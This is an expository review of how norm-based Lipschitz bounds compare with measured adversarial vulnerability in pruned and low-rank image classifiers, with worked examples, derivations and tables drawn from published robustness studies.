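# Norm-based robustness bounds and measured adversarial vulnerability in compressed neural networks

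## What do attacks and norm-based bounds say about a compressed network?

Compressing a neural network makes it smaller or reduces the computing resources it needs, usually by deleting weights, factorising weight matrices or storing numbers at lower precision. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, note that researchers have mostly studied the two separately. They are connected because compression alters the weight matrices, which limit how far the network can amplify a small change.

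We can test how fragile a compressed network is by attacking it and counting the failures, or we can use the norms (roughly, the sizes) of its weight matrices to compute an upper limit on what any attack can achieve. The attack result depends on how good the search was. The bound holds for every attack but may be far above what any attacker achieves, so an alarming bound and a mild attack result can both be correct for the same network.

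### Attacks and their budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make image classifiers fail. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class, and found one for every sample on every network they tried. The direction of these adversarial perturbations matters far more than their size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

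To compare attacks fairly, researchers fix a budget, the maximum size of the perturbation. An ℓ2 budget limits its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any single input number. Barsbey and colleagues use budgets of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ on networks trained from the start to resist attacks, and a quarter of those values on ordinary networks. The two scales are not interchangeable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

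Within the budget, the attacker wants the perturbation that raises the network's loss (its training measure of error) the most. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step method, the fast gradient sign method: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then move every input number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead. Under an ℓ∞ budget each step is

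$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss})\right),$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the point back inside the budget by clipping any number that has moved too far. (Despite the name, the method climbs the loss; it descends on the negative of the loss.) The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget, repeats the step until the loss stops rising, and may restart from other points and keep the worst result.

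In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search rarely misses perturbations much worse than those it finds. It is not proof, and they acknowledge that isolated perturbations of this kind could still exist.

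Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack within a given budget. The robustness gap is either the fall in accuracy or the rise in average loss that the attack causes. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained an ordinary 18-layer image network that scored 92.95% on clean images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, cut that to 0.28% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a gap of nearly 93 percentage points in accuracy. The fall in accuracy cannot exceed the clean accuracy, but the rise in loss has no such limit, so the two measures can rank two networks differently.

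### Four ways to compress

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, typically the smallest, wherever they are in the matrix. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, which are rows of the weight matrix, or whole filters in a convolutional network. This leaves a smaller matrix, which makes it easy to reduce computation.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries; at rank 50 the two factors have 100,000 in total. An engineer can get the factors by dropping the small singular values of a trained matrix or by training them directly. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits, such as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit floating-point number, which changes most weights slightly.

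An uncompressed matrix can also be compressible, if a few of its rows or singular values dominate the rest. Most of the networks that Barsbey and colleagues compare are uncompressed and differ in how compressible they are.

### From weight matrices to a bound

The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Its value depends on how one measures length. For Euclidean length it is the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm. For ℓ∞, as Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, set out, it is the largest row total after taking absolute values. Take the matrix

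$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of W are 6.71 and 2.24, so its spectral norm is 6.71. Its rows sum to 3 and 9, so its ℓ∞ operator norm is 9. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is 7.07. It measures overall scale and is never smaller than the spectral norm. The input (1, 1) is a worst case for both the spectral and ℓ∞ operator norms, since W maps it to (3, 9).

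The Lipschitz constant extends the same idea from a matrix to a whole network. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, either over all inputs (global) or near one input (local). Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large networks. An upper bound is easy to compute, and Szegedy and colleagues derived one by bounding each layer separately.

Suppose each layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_k$, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Feed in $x$ and then $x + a$. The bias is the same both times and cancels out of the difference. The matrix stretches the difference by at most $\|W_k\|$. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart than they already were. So after one layer the two signals differ by at most $\|W_1\|\,\|a\|$, and that difference is what enters the next layer. Repeating the argument through K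 layers gives the product-of-norms bound:

$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\| \cdots \|W_K\|.$$

The same proof works in either norm. It needs small adjustments for skip connections and pooling layers, but attention layers are a bigger problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. The plain product therefore suits fully connected and convolutional networks.

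The product of the layer norms also grows quickly. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth; ten layers that each double a vector's length would allow a factor of 1,024. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the norms of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early image network, and got values between 2.75 and 11. These multiply to about 790,000, even without the normalisation layers. They caution that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. Barsbey and colleagues consider the product overly pessimistic, partly because it assumes that the directions each layer stretches most line up perfectly with those of the next.

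### From a bound to a certificate

To turn a Lipschitz bound into a guarantee about one input, compare it with the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. The prediction changes only if some rival's score catches up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

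can make that happen to a correctly classified input.

The √2 arises because a perturbation can change two scores at once. A perturbation of length $\|a\|$ can move the vector of scores by at most $L\|a\|$. The gap between the top score and another score shrinks most when the top score falls and the other rises by $L\|a\|/\sqrt{2}$ each, which reduces the gap by $\sqrt{2}\,L\|a\|$. If L is 10 and the margin is 3, the certified radius is about 0.21. With AlexNet's product in place of L, even a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of only nine millionths. For ℓ∞, Luo and colleagues' general formula has 2 in place of √2, with the Lipschitz constant also measured in ℓ∞.

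Any valid upper bound on L works in the formula, and a smaller one certifies robustness to larger perturbations. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses a constant that holds only near the given input. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that uses the difference between two classes' last-layer weights instead of treating every pair of classes alike.

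The Lipschitz constant also limits the rise in loss. For two classes and logistic loss, the loss never changes faster than the score, so it rises by at most the budget times the Lipschitz constant of the score. Barsbey and colleagues start from this inequality and rewrite the constant in terms of compressibility.

### The bracket around true robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius covers the budget. True robust accuracy is the share that would survive the worst perturbation in the budget, whether or not anyone can find it. Chiron and colleagues write the relationship as a bracket:

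certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The right-hand inequality holds because an attack can fail to find a successful perturbation that exists. The image then counts as robust, so attacks understate vulnerability, and the error can be large. In gradient masking, gradients mislead an attack and the network looks more robust than it is. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe how often such problems have misled researchers. A better attack defeated defensive distillation, a prominent defence that worked by masking gradients. Soon after ICLR 2018 accepted its papers, another group reported that many of the defences among them did not protect adequately.

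The norm-based bounds on the left-hand side err in the other direction and overstate vulnerability, because an image may be safe even when the bound is too large to certify it.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket a network's true robust accuracy only when both are measured at the same perturbation budget. For a network whose Lipschitz constant was limited to 4, Chiron and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 62.12% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 51.80%. The certified figure can be higher because it covers an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), while the attack had a budget of 0.5. With a limit of 128, certified accuracy at 0.14 drops to 0.77%, although the network still classifies 32.76% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 0.5. From these figures alone, its true robust accuracy at 0.14 could be anywhere from 0.77% to its clean accuracy of 88.55%.

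### A classifier small enough to solve

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can compute the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction exactly, instead of bounding its size from above and below. Let the score be $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (3, -4)$, and let a positive score mean the first class. The input $x = (0.4, -0.2)$ belongs to that class and scores 2.

Under an ℓ2 budget the worst perturbation points straight against the weights. The length of w is 5, so a budget of 0.3 can lower the score by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The perturbation (−0.18, 0.24) does exactly that and leaves a score of 0.5. The bound on the change in score is attained, with nothing to spare. The certified radius is 2/5 = 0.4, which is also the true distance to the decision boundary. (There is one score here, so the √2 does not appear.)

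Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker changes every input value by the full budget, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) retraces this argument, which explains why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. In the example, the absolute weights total 7, so a budget of 0.2 lowers the score by 1.4, to 0.6. With 3,072 weights of size 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the worst perturbation moves the score by 9.6, while a perturbation of the same size with random signs would typically move it by about 0.17.

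Even here, a bound on the loss is looser than a bound on the score. The ℓ2 attack raises the logistic loss from 0.13 to 0.47, a rise of 0.35, while the bound on that rise is 1.5. The bound is loose because it uses the steepest slope of the logistic curve throughout, and the curve is flatter where the classifier is confident.

Pruning the smaller weight leaves $w = (0, -4)$. The norm falls from 5 to 4, which lowers the bound on the rise in loss from 1.5 to 1.2. But the clean score also drops, from 2 to 0.8, and an attack with the same budget of 0.3 now takes it to −0.4. The classifier therefore gets the attacked input wrong, which it classified correctly before pruning, and the actual rise in loss increases from 0.35 to 0.54. Pruning lowered the bound but made the classifier more fragile, because the bound depends only on the norm, while the actual rise in loss also depends on the margin.

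### Looseness and tracking

Looseness is the ratio of a bound to the quantity it bounds, so a ratio of 1 means the bound is exact. Tracking is how closely the bound's ranking of networks by vulnerability matches the measured ranking. A tighter bound does not necessarily track better. In the invented numbers below, both bounds are valid upper limits on the rise in loss for all four networks.

| Network | Measured rise in loss | Bound A | Bound B |
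|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| Lightly pruned | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Heavily pruned | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Low-rank | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.52 |

Bound A is ten times too high for all four networks, but it ranks them correctly. Bound B is at most 3.25 times too high and is almost exact for the low-rank network, but it ranks the four in reverse order. B is therefore better for an engineer who needs a guarantee for one network. A is better for choosing which of the four to deploy, because relying on B would mean picking the most fragile one.

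A bound can rank networks in the wrong order when its looseness varies from one network to the next. The low-rank network's measured gap is 2.5 times that of the uncompressed network, so a bound reverses their order only if it is more than 2.5 times as loose on the uncompressed network as on the low-rank one. Bound B is about 3.1 times as loose, so it reverses them. A bound could be thousands of times too high and still rank the networks perfectly if that factor stayed roughly constant, but when two networks have nearly equal gaps, even a small variation in the factor can reverse their order.

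## What do attacks find as networks are pruned or reduced in rank?

In most attacks on compressed networks, heavy pruning and large cuts in rank make a network easier to fool, and robust accuracy starts to fall before clean accuracy does. Mild pruning often reduces robustness only slightly and sometimes improves it. Published results look more contradictory than this because researchers have compressed different networks in different ways, and some used attacks too weak to reveal much, or perturbation budgets so large that robust accuracy fell almost to zero. We need to know which measured rankings to trust before we can judge whether a bound tracks vulnerability.

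### Early results pointed both ways

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, reported that pruned networks tended to be more robust than the originals until sparsity passed a threshold, after which robustness fell. According to a review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Guo and colleagues removed weights step by step from small LeNet networks on MNIST, and from a ResNet-32 and a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). They then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and with DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which both search for a small ℓ2 perturbation.

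Guo and colleagues also explained the benefit theoretically, arguing that deleting weights lowers an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) makes a similar argument. But this bound only shrinks as weights are removed, so it can explain the early gain in robustness but not the later loss.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite in an unpublished 2018 study that Pavlitska and colleagues describe. Pruning an ordinary network left its clean accuracy about the same but made it less robust to the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeded against both the pruned and the original network. After adversarial training, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with less than half its parameters pruned was slightly more accurate and more robust than the original.

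In their review, Pavlitska and colleagues name two studies in which pruning helped without adversarial training, the one by Guo and colleagues and a 2021 study by Jordao and Pedrini. Both groups retrained the network after pruning, and neither attacked it with PGD. The lack of PGD attacks is a weakness, especially for Jordao and Pedrini, who relied heavily on the one-step method. It matters less for Guo and colleagues, who used DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which both take many steps. Pavlitska and colleagues' most consistent finding across the literature was that robustness drops before accuracy once compression passes some critical ratio.

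### AutoAttack on pruned networks

AutoAttack is a harder test that combines four attacks, listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One increases the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other targets a chosen wrong class using a loss based on differences between class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it can catch some cases of gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack has standard settings, which removes one common way of weakening an attack by accident.

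*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) used AutoAttack to retest methods that try to prune a network without losing robustness, nearly always with the help of adversarial training. It applied 11 available implementations to ResNet18 and VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the results for three methods that remove individual weights from a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

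| Method | Dense network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |

All the pruned networks are less robust than the dense ones they came from, but by very different amounts. HARP, which learns how much to prune from each layer, loses about four points of robust accuracy at 90% pruning and then holds steady up to 99%. PwoA, which trains the pruned network to imitate a robust dense one, loses more than 20 points. Between 90% and 95% pruning, PwoA's clean accuracy falls by 0.7 points and its robust accuracy by 4.1, which fits the order described in the review.

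How much vulnerability appears to change here also depends on whether a bound is compared with robust accuracy or with the robustness gap in accuracy. Pruning 99% of weights with HYDRA, which scores each weight by its importance for robustness, lowers robust accuracy by 8 points. Clean accuracy falls nearly as much, so the gap only grows from 32.4 to 33.4 points.

On SVHN, moderate pruning sometimes improves robustness. The HARP ResNet18's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 42.08% when dense to 45.95% with 95% of its weights removed, then falls to 34.42% with 99% removed. Its clean accuracy at 99% is 93.38%, higher than the dense network's 90.70%, so the loss of robustness can't be detected from clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues described the same rise and fall under a much weaker attack. Barsbey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues that also found moderate sparsity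 helpful and excessive sparsity harmful.

*Two is Better than One* (2025) goes further and states that earlier adversarial pruning methods all failed to preserve robustness at high sparsity. This fits most rows in the benchmark, but HARP on CIFAR-10 is a clear exception.

The retest also shows how much a weaker attack can overstate a network's robustness. The PGD figures in the original papers were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the AutoAttack figures Piras and colleagues measured. For a ResNet18 pruned by 90% with the TwinRep method, the published figure was 49.30% and theirs was 42.93%. They had to prune the networks again, sometimes to a different sparsity, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 6.4-point difference for TwinRep is larger than the total drop from pruning 90% of the weights with HARP.

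### Networks trained to be compressible

Pruning changes which weights remain, how large they are, and often how long the network has trained. Barsbey and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of concentrating each layer's weight in a few rows or filters. They left most of their networks uncompressed and trained them with a group lasso penalty, which produces this concentration. If concentration alone does harm, these networks should become more vulnerable to attacks even without compression.

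Group lasso also shrinks the weights overall, which could improve robustness and hide the effect of compressibility. An experiment with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 therefore used a version that responds to how unequal the rows are and ignores their overall scale. Under AutoPGD, a component of AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy rose slightly and then fell as the network became more compressible. The decline also appeared with the fast gradient sign method, Square Attack and full AutoAttack. Under adversarial training, with the standard budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was higher overall but declined in much the same way.

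With ordinary group lasso, a very weak penalty again made the ResNet18 more robust, and a stronger one made it less so. According to Barsbey and colleagues, the penalty makes the weights smaller, which improves robustness, but also more concentrated, which reduces it and eventually outweighs the benefit. This might partly explain why mild sparsification so often looks beneficial.

They also fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer, a variant that attends to small windows of the image, on SVHN. Others had pretrained both on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack is AutoPGD at 2/255, their usual convention for such networks.

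| Strength of penalty | ViT, clean | ViT, robust | Swin, clean | Swin, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.920 | 0.383 | 0.889 | 0.384 |
| 0.001 | 0.926 | 0.362 | 0.877 | 0.360 |
| 0.005 | 0.921 | 0.369 | 0.887 | 0.357 |
| 0.01 | 0.893 | 0.219 | 0.880 | 0.326 |
| 0.05 | 0.873 | 0.123 | 0.881 | 0.155 |
| 0.1 | 0.829 | 0.111 | 0.875 | 0.083 |

The Swin results are more convincing than the ViT results. Swin's robust accuracy falls from 0.384 to 0.083 while its clean accuracy falls by only 0.014, so worse performance on the task can't explain the loss of robustness. In the ViT, robust accuracy falls from 0.383 to 0.111, but clean accuracy also falls, from 0.920 to 0.829. At the last step, the gap between the ViT's clean and robust accuracy shrinks from 0.750 to 0.718 even though robust accuracy is still falling, because clean accuracy falls faster.

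In Barsbey and colleagues' results for the Swin Transformer, all six values in the row labelled as adversarial loss minus test loss equal clean accuracy minus robust accuracy to three decimals. With no penalty the value is 0.889 − 0.384 = 0.505, and with the strongest penalty it is 0.875 − 0.083 = 0.792. They present the row as a sign that the pattern holds for loss as well as accuracy, but it isn't separate evidence about cross-entropy loss. The distinction matters for comparing attacks with bounds, because their bound limits the rise in loss. They do compare the bound with a measured rise in loss elsewhere, on a small MNIST network. The bound doesn't cover transformers, since they derive it for fully connected networks.

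### Pruning a compressible network

Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from every layer of two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, one ordinary and one made compressible with a penalty of 0.1. Before pruning, the ordinary network had higher clean and robust accuracy. As the pruning ratio rose, it lost accuracy on both measures, while the compressible network retained its accuracy considerably better. The compressible network did not match the ordinary network's unpruned accuracy at any pruning ratio.

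The ordinary network is therefore the better choice if every filter will be kept, but the compressible one is better if most must be removed. A bound computed before pruning is not enough to choose between them, because the two networks respond so differently to losing the same share of filters.

Pavlitska and colleagues found that most pruned networks were more robust with retraining than without it. Barsbey and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained ResNet18 at various ratios and fine-tuned each result. As pruning increased, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when they fine-tuned on adversarial examples. These findings are compatible because retraining can restore some of the robustness lost to pruning and far more of the clean accuracy. In that case, clean accuracy makes the network's recovery look more complete than it is. Studies that retrain after pruning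 also measure something different from studies that don't.

### Low-rank networks

Reducing a network's rank can make it less robust even when its clean accuracy barely changes. In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) trained networks whose weight matrices are kept as products of thin factors throughout training, with ranks that adapt along the way. They mainly propose a remedy that controls the singular values, but they also compare dense networks with low-rank ones trained without it. The attack is a one-step fast gradient sign method with an ℓ2 budget. UCM is a dataset of aerial photographs. Each cell gives the accuracy of the dense network and then of the low-rank one, in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

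| Network and data | Parameters removed | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 95.3% | 94.40 / 93.92 | 76.40 / 72.41 | 54.96 / 43.39 |
| VGG11, UCM | 94.9% | 94.23 / 93.70 | 78.66 / 67.55 | 39.45 / 28.92 |
| ViT, UCM | 86.7% | 96.72 / 96.38 | 92.18 / 82.10 | 89.71 / 62.45 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 89.82 / 89.23 | 63.78 / 59.55 | 34.97 / 28.74 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 73.4% | 95.42 / 95.39 | 63.66 / 61.62 | 32.09 / 30.32 |

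The low-rank network does worse than the dense one in every row at both budgets, by anywhere from under 2 points for the ViT on CIFAR-10 to 27 points for the ViT on UCM. At a smaller budget of 0.05, however, the low-rank VGG16 does better than the dense one on UCM, at 87.95% against 86.71%.

A different attack can reverse the order. In the fourth row of the table, the dense VGG16 on CIFAR-10 looks more robust than the low-rank one. Schotthöfer and colleagues also attacked the same two kinds of network with Mixup at a strength of 0.1, which left the dense network with 37.36% accuracy and the low-rank one with 59.88%. Because results can depend this much on the attack, AutoAttack takes the worst result from several attacks for each image. The one-step attack in the table is weak by that standard, and a stronger one might well change the size of the differences there.

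The timing of the rank reduction also matters. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, under an ℓ1 version of the one-step attack with a budget of 0.006, the dense network kept 53.71% accuracy, and the network trained at low rank, with nearly 95% fewer parameters, kept 47.56%. For a network pruned through its singular values, Schotthöfer and colleagues quote 36.98% from earlier literature at only 50% compression. All three networks had clean accuracies between 89% and 90%. The comparison is rough because the last figure comes from other people's experiments, but it is hard to ignore that the pruned network scored more than ten points below the low-rank-trained one despite being less compressed.

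### Attacks made for another network

An attacker who can't see the compressed network may craft perturbations on the dense original and hope that they transfer. This is a realistic threat, but a poor way to measure how fragile the compressed network is. On UCM, Schotthöfer and colleagues found that the low-rank VGG16 had 91.81% accuracy on perturbed images made for the dense network at a budget of 0.1. When they attacked the low-rank network directly with the same method and budget, its accuracy was nearly 20 points lower, at 72.41%.

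In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) pruned 10% to 50% of the filters from four ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fine-tuning along the way. They used only transferred attacks, testing each pruned network on images perturbed to fool the dense one. Accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that pruning does not undermine robustness.

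The transfer alone would make the pruned networks look more robust than they are, but the budgets are a bigger problem. The PGD budget was 0.3, almost ten times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. On CIFAR-10, this left the dense ResNet50 with 7.8% accuracy and the version with half its filters pruned with 8.3%. For VGG19, the figures were 7.7% and 7.6%. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. When accuracy is this low, a network that had lost most of its robustness to pruning would look the same as one that had lost none.

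The benchmark's Carlini–Wagner results leave more room for differences between pruned and unpruned networks, and those differences are mixed. Pruning half of ResNet50's filters lowered its accuracy under attack from 68.3% to 60.4%, but its clean accuracy fell by almost as much, from 78.1% to 70.4%. DenseNet121 lost 5.2 points under attack and 2.0 on clean images, while VGG19 improved on both. The benchmark is better evidence about how well attacks transfer to pruned networks than about whether pruning is safe.

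### Budgets that leave nothing to compare

Scores near zero (a floor effect) are a problem for any ordinary network attacked under a standard budget. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without robust training below 10% accuracy, so its main comparison uses weaker attacks.

Barsbey and colleagues show how quickly differences in robustness disappear from test results as the attack budget grows. They trained one ViT on CIFAR-10 with no adversarial examples and another with 5% adversarial examples in each training batch. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the networks' accuracy under attack was 11.1% and 33.3%. It fell to 0.2% and 6.1% at 4/255, and to 0.0% and 0.2% at 8/255. The second network is more robust, but a test at 8/255 alone would barely show it. They therefore use a smaller budget for ordinary networks.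 This seems better than weakening the attack, because a weak attack may miss more adversarial examples on one network than on another.

A floor in robust accuracy also distorts the accuracy gap. If robust accuracy is zero for every network, the gap equals clean accuracy, and the most accurate network counts as the most vulnerable. A bound could then appear to track the gap, or fail to track it, for reasons unrelated to robustness. The rise in loss avoids this problem because it has no upper limit.

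Even well above the floor, the ranking of pruning methods can depend on the perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues used an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation for each image, which gives robust accuracy at every budget at once. They compared networks pruned by HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird at equal sparsity on CIFAR-10. HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird typically in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA at larger budgets. Most papers test only at 8/255. A Lipschitz bound on the rise in loss grows in proportion to the budget, so it gives the same ranking at every budget and can't reflect these changes.

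### What was removed, and compared with what

Removing whole filters usually reduces robustness more than removing the same share of individual weights. In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 pruned by 90% with HARP scored 45.40% under AutoAttack after weight pruning and 41.59% after filter pruning. With PwoA, the scores were 45.35% and 28.56%. TwinRep was the exception, with 42.93% for weights and 44.30% for filters. Much of the early evidence in favour of pruning, including that of Guo and colleagues, concerns individual weights, while the warnings from Barsbey and colleagues mainly concern rows, filters and singular values. In a small experiment on MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues found that encouraging sparsity in individual weights could offset the harm from concentrated rows under ℓ∞ attacks, but had no comparable effect on the harm from concentrated singular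 values under ℓ2 attacks.

Robust accuracy also depends on how pruning is distributed across layers. When Piras and colleagues removed the smallest weights of a ResNet18, it kept 30.04% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. When they used the same criterion with a simple rule that sets a different sparsity for each layer, the network kept 36.98% at the same overall sparsity, more than PwoA achieved with a far more elaborate procedure.

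An ordinary network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 is so low that pruning can't reduce it much further, but an adversarially trained network may start near 50% and can lose much more. If researchers continue adversarial training after pruning, their result combines the damage from pruning with the benefit of the extra training.

Some studies compare a pruned network with the large one it came from, and others with a network of the same size trained from scratch. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Ye and colleagues (2019) got high accuracy and robustness by pruning large networks during adversarial training, whereas adversarially training a network of comparable size from scratch could fall short of this. A pruned network can therefore be more robust than one of the same size trained from scratch and still be less robust than the large network it came from.

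## How does compression change a norm-based bound?

Compression can raise a norm-based bound, lower it or leave it unchanged. Deleting rows or small singular values from a trained weight matrix never increases its spectral norm. Training a network so that a few singular values dominate tends to increase the norm, provided the total size of the weights stays the same. Barsbey and colleagues derived a bound that depends explicitly on how strongly a few singular values dominate. As a matrix becomes more compressible, their bound rises partly because the norm rises and partly because one step in the proof becomes looser.

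### Dominant terms, remainder and spread

A list of numbers, such as the singular values of a weight matrix, can be compressed by keeping only the k largest. Barsbey and colleagues describe how compressible the list is with two more numbers. The remainder, ε, is the discarded numbers' share of the total. The spread, β, describes how unequal the kept numbers are, with the smallest equal to (1 − β) times the largest.

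Their example compares the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1). With k = 2, both have a remainder of 2/14, or about 0.14, but the spread is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second, because the second list's two dominant terms are equal.

The list contains a matrix's singular values for low-rank compression, or the sum of absolute values in each row for pruning whole neurons. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the operator norm ten times larger without changing k, ε or β, so compressibility alone can't determine the norm. The bound therefore also includes the Frobenius norm, which measures scale.

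### Deriving the bound for one layer

Let the singular values of an h by h matrix W be σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₕ, so that the spectral norm is σ₁. The k largest add up to (1 − ε) of the total, and each of them is at least (1 − β)σ₁. Therefore

$$k(1-\beta)\,\sigma_1 \le (1-\epsilon)(\sigma_1 + \cdots + \sigma_h).$$

The next step replaces the sum on the right with the Frobenius norm, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. When the sum of squares is fixed, h numbers have the largest total if they are all equal, and that total is √h times the Frobenius norm. Substituting this and rearranging gives Theorem 3.1(b):

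$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F.$$

The bound rises when fewer singular values dominate, when the dominant ones are more unequal, or when the rest contribute less. Once the remainder ε is small, shrinking it further has little effect, since 1 − ε can never exceed 1. If k is so large that the kth singular value is zero, β equals 1 and the formula is undefined, so Barsbey and colleagues choose a smaller k.

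Barsbey and colleagues deliberately accepted a somewhat looser bound to get a formula that separates structure from scale. The formula doesn't make the spectral norm easier to compute, because the singular values needed for ε and β include the largest one, which is the spectral norm.

### Why the bound grows faster than the norm

If a layer of width 100 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and exactly k nonzero singular values, all equal, then ε and β are both 0. Each nonzero singular value is 10/√k, and the bound is 100/k.

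| Equal singular values (k) | True spectral norm | Bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 25 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 100 | 10.00 |

The norm rises as the matrix becomes more compressible, but the bound rises faster. As k falls from 100 to 10, the norm grows by a factor of 3.16 and the bound by a factor of 10. Below k = 10, the bound is looser than the Frobenius norm, which is also an upper bound on the spectral norm.

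The gap between the bound and the true norm comes from the step that introduced √h. That step is exact only when all 100 singular values are equal, which is the least compressible case. When only k of them are nonzero, their sum is at most √k times the Frobenius norm. Replacing √h with √k changes the bound to 10/√k, which equals the true norm.

For any matrix, the looseness of Theorem 3.1(b) is the product of two factors:

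$$\frac{\text{average of the top } k}{\sigma_k}\times\frac{\sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_F}{\sigma_1+\cdots+\sigma_h}.$$

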